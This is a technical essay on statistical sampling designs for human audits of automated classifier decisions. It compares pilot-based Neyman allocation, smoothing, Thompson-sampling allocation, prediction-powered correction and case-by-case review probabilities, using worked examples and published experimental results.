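A pilot can also overestimate a band's error rate, but this does less harm. If it finds one mistake in the top band, the estimated error rate is 10% when the true rate is 1%. If the other estimates were right, the band would get about 62% of the reviews and the variance would be 31% above the optimum. *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) finds the same imbalance in two-wave experiments, where the damage comes from trusting an estimated variance that is too small.

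A larger pilot would help, but it would need 299 reviews in the top band to reduce the chance of finding no mistakes there to 5%, and the band's entire Neyman allocation is 347 reviews.

### Adding half a mistake

Choi and colleagues avoid zero estimates by smoothing. If a pilot of $m$ reviews finds $x$ mistakes, they estimate the error rate as

$$\frac{x+\tfrac12}{m+1},$$

as if the reviewers had also seen half a mistake and half a correct decision. Ten reviews without a mistake then give an error rate of 4.5% and a standard deviation of 0.21, about twice the true value in the top band. The second-stage quotas are proportional to this standard deviation times the number of decisions outside the pilot.

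The table shows the result of a typical pilot.

| Confidence score | Mistakes in 10 | Smoothed error rate | Later reviews | Total | Neyman quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and over | 0 | 4.5% | 485 | 495 | 347 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 0 | 4.5% | 162 | 172 | 228 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 1 | 13.6% | 133 | 143 | 174 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 2 | 22.7% | 98 | 108 | 140 |
| under 0.80 | 3 | 31.8% | 72 | 82 | 111 |
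| All | 6 | | 950 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Smoothing gives the top band too many reviews, which is the safer mistake. Averaged over every possible pilot, the variance is 24% above the optimum and 11% below that of proportional allocation with no pilot. (These figures use the unbiased estimate described below.)

Quotas based on the previous section's overconfident scores did as well without a pilot, and an equal mix of those quotas and proportional ones did much better. The pilot's advantage is that it doesn't depend on the scores. If every band had a true error rate of 5%, the variance would be 2.4 times that of proportional allocation with the score-based quotas, 1.22 times with the equal mix, and only 1.10 times with the smoothed pilot.

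### How different must the bands be?

A pilot can help only if the differences it detects are larger than its own noise. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, work out when this is the case for experiments with treatment and control groups, and the same mathematics applies to two bands of equal size. They let the main sample grow very large while the pilot stays small, so the error in the estimated standard deviations never disappears.

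When outcomes are normally distributed and the pilot has 20 observations, ten from each of two groups, the estimated Neyman allocation is worse than an equal split unless one group's standard deviation is at least 1.43 times the other's. With a pilot of 50, the threshold falls to 1.23. When errors are rare, a standard deviation ratio of 1.43 means that one band's error rate is about twice the other's. In the invented population, the standard deviations of the two lowest bands differ by a factor of only 1.19, so a small pilot can't usefully distinguish them.

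These thresholds are too optimistic for rare errors. Cai and Rafi show that a pilot is less reliable when the outcomes have high *kurtosis*, which means a few extreme values account for much of the variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and 98 for right-or-wrong verdicts with a 1% error rate.

Cai and Rafi also found that the treatment and control groups often had very similar standard deviations in the first ten completed experiments in an economics registry. Those researchers would probably have gained nothing from a small pilot. The bands of an audit should differ more, since the organisation chose them to differ. Cai and Rafi simulated three remedies, and the best was a rule that pulls the estimated allocation towards an equal split.

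Sukhatme examined the worry about small pilots in 1935, a year after Neyman's paper, and concluded from simulations that Neyman allocation did well with standard deviations estimated from such pilots.

### Combining pilot and later reviews

The organisation has paid for the pilot reviews and will want to use them in the estimate. The obvious method, *pooling*, averages all the verdicts in each band, but it can bias the estimate if the pilot verdicts influenced the quotas.

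For example, suppose the organisation stops reviewing the top band if ten pilot reviews find no mistakes, and otherwise reviews 600 more. In the first case, the estimated error rate stays at zero. In the second, the 600 later reviews outweigh the pilot and bring the estimate back to about 1%. Later reviews therefore correct pilots that overestimate the error rate but not those that underestimate it, so the band's estimate averages 0.11%, about a ninth of the true rate.

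With smoothing, even a mistake-free pilot leads to several hundred more reviews in this band. The average error from pooling is then under 0.01 points. The bias matters most when the pilot is a large share of a band's reviews.

Choi and colleagues remove the bias completely by treating the pilot cases as known and estimating only the rest of the band. If the pilot found $x_h$ mistakes in $m_h$ reviews, and a share $\hat r_h$ of the later reviews found mistakes, the estimate is

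$$\hat p_h=\frac{x_h+(N_h-m_h)\,\hat r_h}{N_h}.$$

For example, if the pilot found no mistakes in the top band and 485 later reviews found five, the estimate would be 59,990 × 5/485 ÷ 60,000, or 1.03%.

The proof holds the pilot verdicts fixed, so $x_h$ and the second-stage quota are known numbers. The later reviews are a simple random sample from the $N_h-m_h$ remaining decisions, so $\hat r_h$ equals the error rate among those decisions on average, whatever the quota. The numerator therefore averages to the true number of mistakes in the band. Since this is true for every possible pilot, it is also true on average over all of them. The proof requires at least one later review in every band that still has unreviewed decisions, even if the pilot found no mistakes there.

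This estimate pays for its unbiasedness with some precision, because the pilot cases represent only themselves. Liu and colleagues, who call the method *completion*, calculate the loss when both stages use proportional allocation. With $P$ pilot reviews out of $n$ in total, and $N$ decisions, the variance is larger than that of an ordinary proportional audit by a factor of

$$\frac{1-P/N}{1-P/n}.$$

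In the experiments, the pilot used a fifth of the budget and people reviewed a quarter of the items, so the loss was 19%. With the same pilot share, the loss would be 25% for an audit of 1% of decisions. If the pilot uses only 50 of 1,000 reviews, the loss is about 5%.

Liu and colleagues recover this loss with a *composite* estimate, which averages the pilot's own error rate with the completion estimate. The organisation fixes the weights before the pilot. Each of the two parts is unbiased, so an average with fixed weights is too. If $n_h^0$ is the number of reviews that the band would get in an ordinary proportional audit, the pilot's weight is

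$$\lambda_h=\frac{m_h\,(N_h-n_h^0)}{n_h^0\,(N_h-m_h)},$$

which is close to $m_h/n_h^0$ when the audit covers a small part of the band. If the band ends up with exactly $n_h^0$ reviews, the composite estimate equals the plain average of all of them.

### Updating after every review

An organisation can keep adjusting the allocation after the pilot. Bennett and Carvalho (2010), in *Online Stratified Sampling*, proposed a method for classifiers that run on large, changing collections such as the web. It sorts items by the classifier's confidence and re-estimates the standard deviations after each human label, gradually approaching the optimal allocation. Druck and McCallum (2011), in *Toward Interactive Training and Evaluation*, tested the method on document classifiers and found that it tended to overstate the differences between bands.

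Even with continual updating, a band can stop receiving reviews. The greedy rule gives the next review to the band with the largest estimated gain. A band with an estimated standard deviation of zero has an estimated gain of zero, so it gets no review, and without a review its estimate never changes.

TS-Neyman, the method of Morikawa and colleagues, keeps the greedy rule but replaces each estimated variance with a random draw from a range of plausible values. This idea, called Thompson sampling, dates from 1933. The audit begins with at least two reviews in every band. The program then draws a variance for each band,

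$$\tilde\sigma_h^2=\frac{\nu_0s_0^2+(n_h-1)s_h^2}{X_h},$$

where $s_h^2$ is the variance of the verdicts so far and $X_h$ is a random number from the chi-square distribution with $\nu_0+n_h-1$ degrees of freedom. The constant $s_0^2$ is an initial guess at the variance, and $\nu_0$ sets how much the guess counts. From each draw the program calculates the gain from one more review, using the greedy rule's formula with $\tilde\sigma_h^2$ in place of $S_h^2$.

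A person reviews one random case from the band with the largest gain. The program updates that band's variance, makes new draws for all the bands and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

If the top band has had ten reviews without a mistake, with $\nu_0=2$ and $s_0^2=0.25$, the numerator is 0.5, and $X_h$ falls between 3.8 and 21.9 in 95% of draws. The drawn variances then lie between 0.023 and 0.13, corresponding to error rates of roughly 2% to 15%. Because the band is so large, its gain is typically about 40 times that of the lowest band after three mistakes in ten reviews, so the top band gets the next review. As reviews accumulate, the draws cluster around the observed variance and the initial guess stops mattering. Morikawa and colleagues tried 12 combinations of the two constants, and the variance of the estimate stayed between 6% below and 4% above that of oracle allocation,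 differences small enough that they could be due to chance.

Every band eventually gets reviewed. If a band gets no reviews, the spread of its draws stays the same while the gains in the other bands shrink roughly with the square of their review counts, so one of its draws will eventually lead to a review. Morikawa and colleagues use this to prove that each band's share of the reviews approaches its share under Neyman allocation, and that the variance approaches the smallest possible. Because the estimate simply pools all the verdicts, the proof establishes accuracy in large audits but not exact unbiasedness in small ones.

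### A test on online comments

To test the method on real errors, Morikawa and colleagues trained a classifier on CivilComments, a public set of online comments labelled for toxicity. They divided the test comments into five equal-sized bands by the classifier's confidence. The error rate ranged from 2.1% in the most confident band to 31.2% in the least confident. The table gives the mean squared error over 500 simulated audits, as a multiple of its value under oracle allocation.

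| Method | 100 reviews | 400 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| H-CLIP-OGD | 1.04 | 0.97 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Equal allocation | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Two-stage, unsmoothed | 1.3 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 15.7 |
| Greedy, unsmoothed | 1.8 | 6.2 | 17.2 | 33.6 |

TS-Neyman stayed within about 8% of the oracle at every budget. Chance can easily move these ratios by 10%, so the 0.90 doesn't mean it beat the oracle. TS-Neyman's advantage over equal allocation was modest, at 7% to 14%, but it appeared at all six budgets tested. Because the bands were the same size, equal allocation was practically the same as proportional allocation.

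The two unsmoothed methods did far worse than ignoring the verdicts. Their ratios nearly doubled when the budget went from 1,000 to 2,000 reviews, as one would expect if some bands were stuck at their starting counts, because the error from those bands would stay the same while the oracle's error shrank. With only two starting reviews, even the band with a 31.2% error rate has a 57% chance of two matching verdicts, which make its estimated variance zero. With a budget of 2,000, the oracle gave that band 703 reviews and TS-Neyman gave it 695, but the greedy method gave it 1,506 on average.

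H-CLIP-OGD, which Morikawa and colleagues adapted from a method for experiments, adjusts the bands' review probabilities in small steps and keeps each at or above a minimum. It did nearly as well as TS-Neyman on the comments, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from continuing to review every band. On an artificial population with error rates from 2% to 35%, TS-Neyman was clearly better. Its error stayed within about 15% of the oracle's, while H-CLIP-OGD's was 17% to 32% above the oracle's and the greedy method's was up to 79 times the oracle's.

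Other results in the same paper could make a small pilot look safer than it is. On measurements drawn from normal and uniform distributions, the unsmoothed greedy method came within 2% of the oracle once it had five starting observations per band. Five continuous measurements are almost never identical, but five verdicts from a band with a 1% error rate are all the same 95% of the time.

TS-Neyman also needs a verdict before it can choose the next case. That suits one reviewer working through a queue. With 20 reviewers who take days over each case, the organisation would have to release cases in batches. Morikawa and colleagues say that batches and delayed verdicts could still upset the early allocation.

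### Learned quotas against score-based quotas

Equal allocation is a fairly easy baseline to beat. Liu and colleagues ran a harder test on their 19 question-answering systems, comparing quotas learned from a pilot with quotas based on the automatic scores. Each audit had 250 reviews across ten bands, and 50 of them went to a proportional pilot, with five per band.

The learned quotas used each band's standard deviation of the difference between the pilot verdicts and the automatic scores. To reduce the effect of noise, Liu and colleagues took the square root of this standard deviation before multiplying it by the number of items left in the band. If any band's estimate was zero, they reverted to quotas proportional to the number of items left in each band.

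The next table compares four ways of setting the later quotas. All four use the same pilots and pool the verdicts. The error ratio is relative to score-based quotas, and coverage is how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true value.

| Later quotas | Systems with lower error | Median error ratio | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based | | 1.00 | 93.75–95.08% |
| Learned | 0 of 19 | 1.10 | 75.24–91.22% |
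| Half learned, half proportional | 8 of 19 | 1.02 | 92.17–94.02% |
| Half learned, half score-based | 17 of 19 | 0.93 | 88.09–93.54% |

For every system, the quotas learned from the pilot did worse than the score-based ones. Five reviews per band are too few even where errors are common. In the highest-scoring band of Post + rerank, the scores were far too high, but there is still about a 26% chance that all five pilot verdicts agree with them. The band then appears to need hardly any more reviews.

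Averaging the learned and score-based quotas gave better results than the score-based quotas alone for 17 of the 19 systems. The two sets of quotas have different errors, and averaging limits the effect of each. Simulated audits using the averaged quotas also identified the best system 99.40% of the time, compared with 98.67% for score-based quotas and 99.07% for a proportional audit with no pilot. On human preferences, however, averaging improved on score-based quotas in only one of eight configurations.

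Druck and McCallum found something similar in 2011. They smoothed the estimates in each band with ten imaginary verdicts, split either evenly between right and wrong or according to the classifier's confidence. The confidence-based version had the lowest error of all the methods in 54 of 72 comparisons. It was significantly better than the evenly split version 43 times and significantly worse once.

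Confidence-based smoothing does little about overconfidence, however. If the scores imply a 0.1% error rate in the top band, ten imaginary verdicts contain an average of 0.01 mistakes. Combining them with ten real reviews that found no mistakes gives an error rate of 0.05%, and the band still gets far too few reviews. Imaginary verdicts split evenly between correct and mistaken would give 25%, which is much too high but safer.

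The pilot in Liu and colleagues' experiment helped even when its verdicts weren't used to set quotas. Score-based quotas beat proportional ones for 13 systems in a single stage, and for 17 when a proportional pilot came first. The pilot allocated a fifth of the reviews proportionally regardless of the scores, so the overall allocation was a partial mix of the two methods.

### Why the reported intervals were too narrow

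The half-and-half mix gave better estimates but unreliable margins of error. In the worst case, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88.09% of the time. Liu and colleagues traced the cause by examining the purely learned quotas, where the problem was worst.

Part of the shortfall in coverage comes from the bias from pooling, which reached 1.83 percentage points. The rest comes from the estimated variance. Using the true variance instead of the estimate raised coverage from 75.24–91.22% to 86.76–95.06%, and also subtracting the bias raised it to 94.74–95.24%.

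The composite estimate and its variance formula are both unbiased, but the estimate's intervals covered the truth only 84.97–92.99% of the time. The estimated variance was right on average because a few very high values offset many low ones. In a typical audit, it was between 55% and 75% of the true variance. An organisation that must publish a margin of error therefore has a good reason to fix its quotas in advance, even if learned quotas would make the estimate itself more precise.

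### Do the two sets of experiments conflict?

TS-Neyman performed close to the oracle, while the learned quotas of Liu and colleagues did worse than quotas that needed no pilot verdicts. These results are compatible because the methods differed and were compared with different baselines. Liu and colleagues set their quotas once, from five reviews per band, and then used them to allocate the other 200 reviews. TS-Neyman updated its allocation after every review, so unlucky early verdicts could skew it only temporarily.

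The baselines also used different amounts of information. In Morikawa and colleagues' test, equal allocation used the confidence scores only to form the bands. Score-based quotas also use the scores to set each band's share of the reviews, and on most of the question-answering systems the scores were a good guide. No experiment here compares TS-Neyman with score-based quotas on the same data, so it is unclear which would perform better.

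Where the tests overlap, quotas set directly from a handful of verdicts consistently do badly, and they improve when random draws, a minimum review rate or a second source of information limits the influence of those verdicts. The interval results don't show whether TS-Neyman's intervals are reliable. Morikawa and colleagues prove that the usual normal intervals are valid in very large audits, but their experiments measure the error of the estimates, not the coverage of the intervals.

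### Earlier audits as a free pilot

An organisation that audits the same system every year can use last year's verdicts as its pilot. These use none of this year's budget, and because the organisation sets the quotas from them before any new review, the ordinary weighted estimate stays unbiased without completion.

An old audit is usually much larger than a pilot, but it can still find too few mistakes in the top band by chance. If last year's audit used the Neyman quota of 347 reviews there, it had a 14% chance of finding one mistake or none. If it found exactly one and the other bands' estimates were right, this year's variance would be 9% above the optimum, or 4% with smoothing. Pooling several years' verdicts would reduce the risk further, as long as the system had stayed the same.

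Quotas set from old verdicts can still outperform proportional ones after the top band's error rate triples, but in the invented population they do worse once that rate passes about 3.8%. If a new kind of claim pushed the rate to 8%, the variance would be 20% higher than under proportional allocation.

Replacing the model is a more serious change, because a score of 0.99 from the new model may mean something different. The old verdicts show only whether the old model was right. The organisation should therefore also keep a record of the correct decision in each case, so that it can run the new model on the same cases and see where it goes wrong.

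Old reviews may also come from an unrepresentative sample. *Active Evaluation of Classifiers on Large Datasets*, by Katariya, Iyer and Sarawagi, starts from such a labelled set, for example web pages that editors picked by hand to test a search engine's classifier. The method smooths each band's accuracy estimate using similar bands. It forms the bands with one part of the labels and estimates accuracy with another, so that the bands don't simply fit chance patterns in the data.

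A set of old verdicts can be good enough for choosing quotas even when it is unfit for estimating the error rate. Verdicts from appeals would probably make every band look error-prone, and the quotas would end up close to proportional. A test set of routine cases is riskier because it could make the top band look perfect. In either case, the organisation should leave the old verdicts out of the new estimate, since random selection this year can't correct for how someone chose the earlier cases.

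## Should the scores also correct the estimate or set a review rate for each case?

The methods so far use confidence scores to sort decisions into bands and sometimes to set quotas. An organisation can also use the scores to predict its overall error rate, then correct that prediction with a sample of reviews. Or it can drop the bands and give every decision its own chance of review. Neither method needs calibrated scores to be unbiased, but banding already provides much of the precision these methods offer.

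### Correcting a prediction with reviews

Let $g_i$ be the error probability that the score implies for decision $i$, and let $y_i$ be the verdict, 1 if the decision is wrong and 0 if it is right. The organisation knows $g_i$ for all $N$ decisions, but it learns $y_i$ only for a sample $s$ of $n$. The *difference estimator* averages the predictions over all the decisions and adds the average gap between verdict and prediction in the sample:

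$$\hat p_{\text{diff}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N g_i+\frac1n\sum_{i\in s}(y_i-g_i).$$

In the earlier example of overconfident scores, the predictions average 3.3%. In a simple random sample, the verdicts would exceed the predictions by 1.7 points on average, and adding that gap to 3.3% gives the true rate of 5%. Bad predictions don't bias the result, because the expected gap in a random sample equals the average gap in the whole population.

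The formula comes from survey sampling. In 2023 Angelopoulos and colleagues built a general framework for machine learning around it, called *prediction-powered inference*.

The variance of the estimate is the variance of the gaps divided by $n$. If the prediction for each decision in the invented population is its band's implied error rate, the correction cuts the variance of the estimate from a simple random sample by 12.6%. Banding with proportional allocation cuts it by 13.0%.

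The correction can also be applied within bands, with a weight $b_h$ for how far to trust it:

$$\hat p=\sum_h W_h\big\{\hat p_h+b_h(\bar g_h-\hat g_h)\big\}.$$

Here $\bar g_h$ is the average prediction in the whole band and $\hat g_h$ is the average among its reviewed cases. A weight of 0 gives the ordinary banded estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the difference estimator. At full weight, subtracting the predictions adds more variation than it removes when true error rates rise by less than half as much as the predictions do. The best weight is the slope of a straight line fitted to verdicts against predictions. PPI++, a later version of prediction-powered inference, estimates this weight from the reviews.

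### Allocating reviews by the size of the gaps

With a full correction, the uncertainty comes from the gaps $y_i-g_i$, so the allocation should be based on them. Mozer and colleagues show that the best quotas are proportional to band size times the standard deviation of the gaps within the band, which is Neyman allocation with gaps in place of verdicts.

For right-or-wrong verdicts in narrow confidence bands, the two allocations hardly differ, because the predictions within a band are nearly equal and subtracting a near-constant barely changes the spread. The allocations can differ a lot when reviewers determine an amount. Suppose an insurer wants to know the average amount it should have paid per claim. Half the claims are hospital claims and half are dental. The insurer's model proposes an amount for every claim, and reviewers work out the correct amount for 1,000 of them.

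| | Hospital | Dental |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of correct amounts | $500 | $100 |
| Standard deviation of gaps | $50 | $100 |
| Reviews if quotas follow the amounts | 833 | 167 |
| Reviews if quotas follow the gaps | 333 | 667 |

Hospital bills vary more, but the model predicts them well. With the correction, quotas based on the gaps give a standard error of $2.37. Quotas based on the amounts give $3.97, which is worse than the $2.50 from an equal split. Without the correction, even the best quotas leave a standard error of $9.49.

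The insurer doesn't know the spread of the gaps or the error rates in advance. StratPPI, which Fisch and colleagues proposed in 2024, estimates the spread from the confidence of an automatic judge, so it can fail in the same way as other score-based quotas.

Mozer and colleagues tested gap-based allocation on two collections of school essays that people had already graded. ChatGPT graded every essay, and the researchers treated only 30% as human-graded. They used MORE, a collection from a trial of a teaching programme, to estimate the programme's effect, and PERSUADE to estimate an average grade. ChatGPT's grades were too high in both collections, especially for the essays it rated highest. The table gives each method's estimated variance, from one sample, as a multiple of the variance with every essay graded by hand.

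| Method | MORE (5,294 essays) | PERSUADE (25,996 essays) |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades only, no bands | 3.28 | 3.31 |
| Corrected, no bands | 2.91 | 2.55 |
| Corrected, bands, proportional | 2.44 | 1.93 |
| Corrected, bands, best quotas | 2.35 | 1.88 |

The best quotas improve on proportional ones by only 3% or 4%, even though the researchers calculated them from the complete human grades. In MORE, the standard deviation of the gaps differed by at most 17% between bands in the same arm of the trial. In PERSUADE, it varied more between bands, but the most variable band held only 592 essays. Mozer and colleagues recommend proportional allocation as the default.

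Neither experiment includes a banded sample without the correction, so the table can't show how much the correction adds once the bands are in place.

### What is left to correct after banding?

When the sample happens to contain too many low-scoring cases, a correction helps by adjusting the estimate for their worse-than-average predictions. In a banded sample, each band already counts at its true share of the population, so there is much less to adjust. If every decision in a band has the same prediction, $\bar g_h$ and $\hat g_h$ are equal and that band's correction is zero.

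The benefit disappears quickly in the detailed version of the invented population, which has ten error rates. Suppose the predictions equal those ten true rates, which no real model could achieve. Under proportional allocation, the correction then reduces the variance as follows.

| Bands | Further cut from the correction |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5% |
| Two, split at 0.95 | 5.0% |
| The original five | 0.6% |

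Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in real human judgements. After the data were split into ten score bands, correcting the estimate with the best possible fixed weights, calculated from the complete data, removed only another 1.00% to 5.27% of the squared error. An auditor would have to estimate the weights, which would lose some of that gain. On the preference datasets, estimating a single stabilised weight for each task group made the error 0.1% to 0.5% larger than making no correction.

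They also varied the number of bands across their eight preference configurations. Each range in the next table is the squared error with a correction, relative to the error with the same bands and no correction.

| Score bands per task group | One fitted line per group | One fitted weight per band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.616–0.945 | 0.618–0.946 |
| 5 | 0.979–1.000 | 1.000–1.022 |
| 10 | 0.992–1.005 | 1.027–1.086 |

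Without score bands, the correction cut the error by 5% to 38%. Ten bands with no correction cut it by 7% to 38% in the same configurations. Both methods get nearly the same gain from the same scores, so combining them adds little to using either alone. Fitting a separate weight in each of ten bands made the estimate worse every time, because each fit used too few judgements.

### A review rate for each case

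The other rival removes the bands. Each decision gets its own probability of review, $\pi_i$, and a computer in effect flips a weighted coin for each one. A reviewed case with a probability of 1 in 50 stands for 50 cases, so the estimate divides by the probability:

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[g_i+\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}(y_i-g_i)\Big],$$

where $\xi_i$ is 1 if decision $i$ is reviewed and 0 if not. The part of the variance that depends on the probabilities is $\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i v_i/\pi_i$, where $v_i$ is the expected squared gap. This is the problem behind Neyman's rule, with each case as a band of its own, a weight of $1/N$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{v_i}$. The solution has the same form:

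$$\pi_i=n\,\frac{\sqrt{v_i}}{\sum_j\sqrt{v_j}}.$$

If the predictions are right, $v_i=g_i(1-g_i)$. Any probability that comes out above 1 has to be capped, as does a quota larger than its band. Zrnic and Candès developed this approach in 2024 under the name *active statistical inference*.

*Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, a 2019 post by Yi Liu on a Google data science blog, explains how YouTube sampled videos by score to estimate the share that break its rules. For the basic estimate, which has no correction, the best probability of sampling a video is proportional to $\sqrt{g_i}$, where $g_i$ is the video's estimated chance of breaking a rule. This is multiplied by the video's share of views if the company wants the prevalence among views. Once the estimate weights each range of scores by its true share, $\sqrt{g_i}$ becomes $\sqrt{g_i(1-g_i)}$, as in Neyman's rule. The two formulas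 are almost identical when $g_i$ is small, but for videos with a 90% chance of breaking a rule, the first gives about three times the review rate of the second, relative to the video's share of views.

YouTube chose the version with score ranges, partly because some verdicts always arrive late. Reviewers may look at the most suspicious videos first, so the missing verdicts would then be mostly for videos with low scores. Dividing by the number reviewed in each range removes this bias, provided that lateness doesn't depend on the verdict among videos with the same score. The method more than tripled the number of violating videos in the sample and made the intervals over 30% narrower. Narrowing them that much without it would take a sample about twice as large.

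### When a probability is far too small

Case-by-case sampling is fragile because a single absurdly confident score can give a case a tiny chance of review. With the overconfident scores from the invented population, the average implied standard deviation is 0.115. Suppose 10,000 of the decisions have an implied error rate of one in a million. With 1,000 reviews in total, each of these decisions has a review probability of about 0.00009, so each one reviewed represents 11,500 decisions.

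If 1% of the 10,000 are wrong, more than 99 audits in 100 will miss all 100 mistakes. Catching one raises an audit's estimate by 11.5 percentage points. The estimate is still right on average, but these 100 mistakes alone give it a standard error of about 1.1 points, twice that of the whole audit under Neyman allocation.

Bands reduce this problem, since every decision in a band has the same review rate and one extreme score can't change it much. Without bands, the usual protection is to mix the probabilities with a uniform rate, as a mixed allocation does with quotas. Zrnic and Candès used an equal mix. In the example, an equal mix makes every probability at least 0.005, so no reviewed case represents more than 200, and the standard error from the 100 mistakes falls to 0.14 points. Yi Liu calls this safeguard *defensive importance sampling* and gives the uniform part a weight of between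 0.1 and 0.5. RobustASI, which Li and colleagues published in 2026, uses a pilot to adjust the sampling rule for errors in the uncertainty estimates.

Mixing doesn't fix the margin of error when reviewers find no mistakes in a low-risk group. In one of Yi Liu's simulations with 1,000 reviews, the estimated standard error was on average 40% too small when this happened. YouTube chose *stratified Wilson intervals*, which add imaginary verdicts to each band. The number added depends on the width of the overall interval. In simulations with five bands, these intervals were slightly too wide, while the usual normal intervals did poorly until the sample reached about 100,000.

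### Case-by-case sampling against bands

Liu and colleagues tested RobustASI on their 19 question-answering systems, with an expected 250 human judgements for each. They compared it with a control that used the same pilot, estimator and budget but gave all the remaining answers the same chance of review. RobustASI had lower squared error than the control for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat a plain proportional sample from ten score bands for only four. The original active method, with its reviews capped at the budget, beat the proportional sample for seven.

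Choosing cases individually is clearly worthwhile compared with the control, which chooses them uniformly. But the bands get much of the same benefit without a pilot or unequal weights. They also fix how many cases come from each range of scores, which is left to chance when each case is selected by a coin flip.

Coin flips also leave the total number of judgements to chance. RobustASI used more than 250 in about 48% of the runs. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison, giving the bands the same number of judgements as each run had used, and the counts stayed at four and seven.

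Using individual probabilities may gain little. In the detailed invented population, going from five bands to ten saved only about 16 reviews in 1,000, even with every error rate known.

### Where the rivals do better

Corrections are most useful when an organisation can't form enough bands. It may have inherited a simple random sample, or it may have several good predictors of error. Crossing five confidence bands with six types of claim and four regions would make 120 bands, with about eight reviews each in an audit of 1,000. Correcting the estimate with a single prediction that combines all three predictors doesn't require any more bands. The prediction has to come from data other than the verdicts it will correct, or the estimate may be biased.

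A biased estimate might be justified when the audit is very small. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure rate together with an automatic judge's error rates, which it restricts to a plausible range taken from the human verdicts. This introduces some bias but reduces variance. A version with separate estimates in bands of judge confidence had up to about 30% less squared error than the strongest competitor, with the largest gains where human labels were scarcest. The method could suit a developer comparing prototypes, but it suits a published error rate less well because readers can't tell whether the bias makes the rate too high or too low.

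Correcting the estimate is also more attractive when the audit measures amounts rather than right-or-wrong verdicts, as the insurer's example shows. Knowing that a decision has a 12% chance of being wrong rather than 10% barely helps predict the verdict, whereas a good prediction of a bill can account for nearly all of the variation, even within a band. This advantage depends on predicting the amounts well, though. An audit of losses is closer to the right-or-wrong case when most cases lose nothing and a few lose a lot.

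Some audits estimate something other than an average. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) mostly estimates odds ratios, which compare how common a condition is in two groups. Its method, OPAL, sets the review probability as a smooth function of the model's uncertainty and chooses the function that minimises the estimated variance of the final result. Cases with similar uncertainty get similar review probabilities, so a single bad score does less harm.

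The largest experiment used 19,596 chest X-rays and an existing image classifier to compare the odds of an enlarged heart in patients under and over 40. People labelled 10% to 20% of the images. At best, OPAL was as precise as a plain random sample with nearly three times as many labels, and it beat both uniform sampling with a correction and sampling in proportion to uncertainty. It also performed best on 746 breast cancer images, where the classifier was poor and sampling in proportion to uncertainty was barely better than using human labels alone.

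Part of this advantage probably comes from how OPAL divides labels between the two groups. Only 21% of the X-ray patients were under 40, and few of them had the condition. For equally uncertain images, the variance formula gives the younger group about seven times the review rate of the older group. The uncertainty-based method split its labels by group size. Ma and Candès acknowledge in the breast cancer experiment that a different split could have helped that method. OPAL's lead was smaller in a protein experiment with more balanced groups. An auditor could get that part of the gain with two age bands and Neyman's rule. The experiments show that OPAL improves on other case-by-case methods, but none of them compares it with a design that uses score bands.

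Gap-based allocation also suits an organisation that needs many separate averages, such as an error rate for each of 100 automated processes. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, divide human labels among tasks by the square-root rule for unequal costs, with $a_q=w_qA_q$. Here $w_q$ is the importance of task $q$, and $A_q$ is the variance of the gaps after the best weighting of the predictions. Their method starts with three labels per task and updates its estimate of $A_q$ after each new label. It adds a bonus to tasks with few labels, so that a low early estimate of $A_q$ doesn't leave a hard task short of labels for long.

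In a simulation with 100 tasks, the method needed up to 22.7% fewer labels than an equal split to reach the same accuracy when both used the correction. On real data, it saved at most 4.5%. For that test, Ye and colleagues used 68 survey questions that people had answered and that GPT-4.1-mini had also answered in the role of each respondent.

The gap variances in the survey ranged from 0.024 to 0.239, which justifies only a threefold difference in labels between questions, and most questions were well inside that range. The model gave every respondent the same answer on 21 of the 68 questions, so its answers couldn't be used to correct the estimates for those questions. When Ye and colleagues made importance, cost and difficulty all vary together, the method's squared error was up to 40% lower than that of an equal split.
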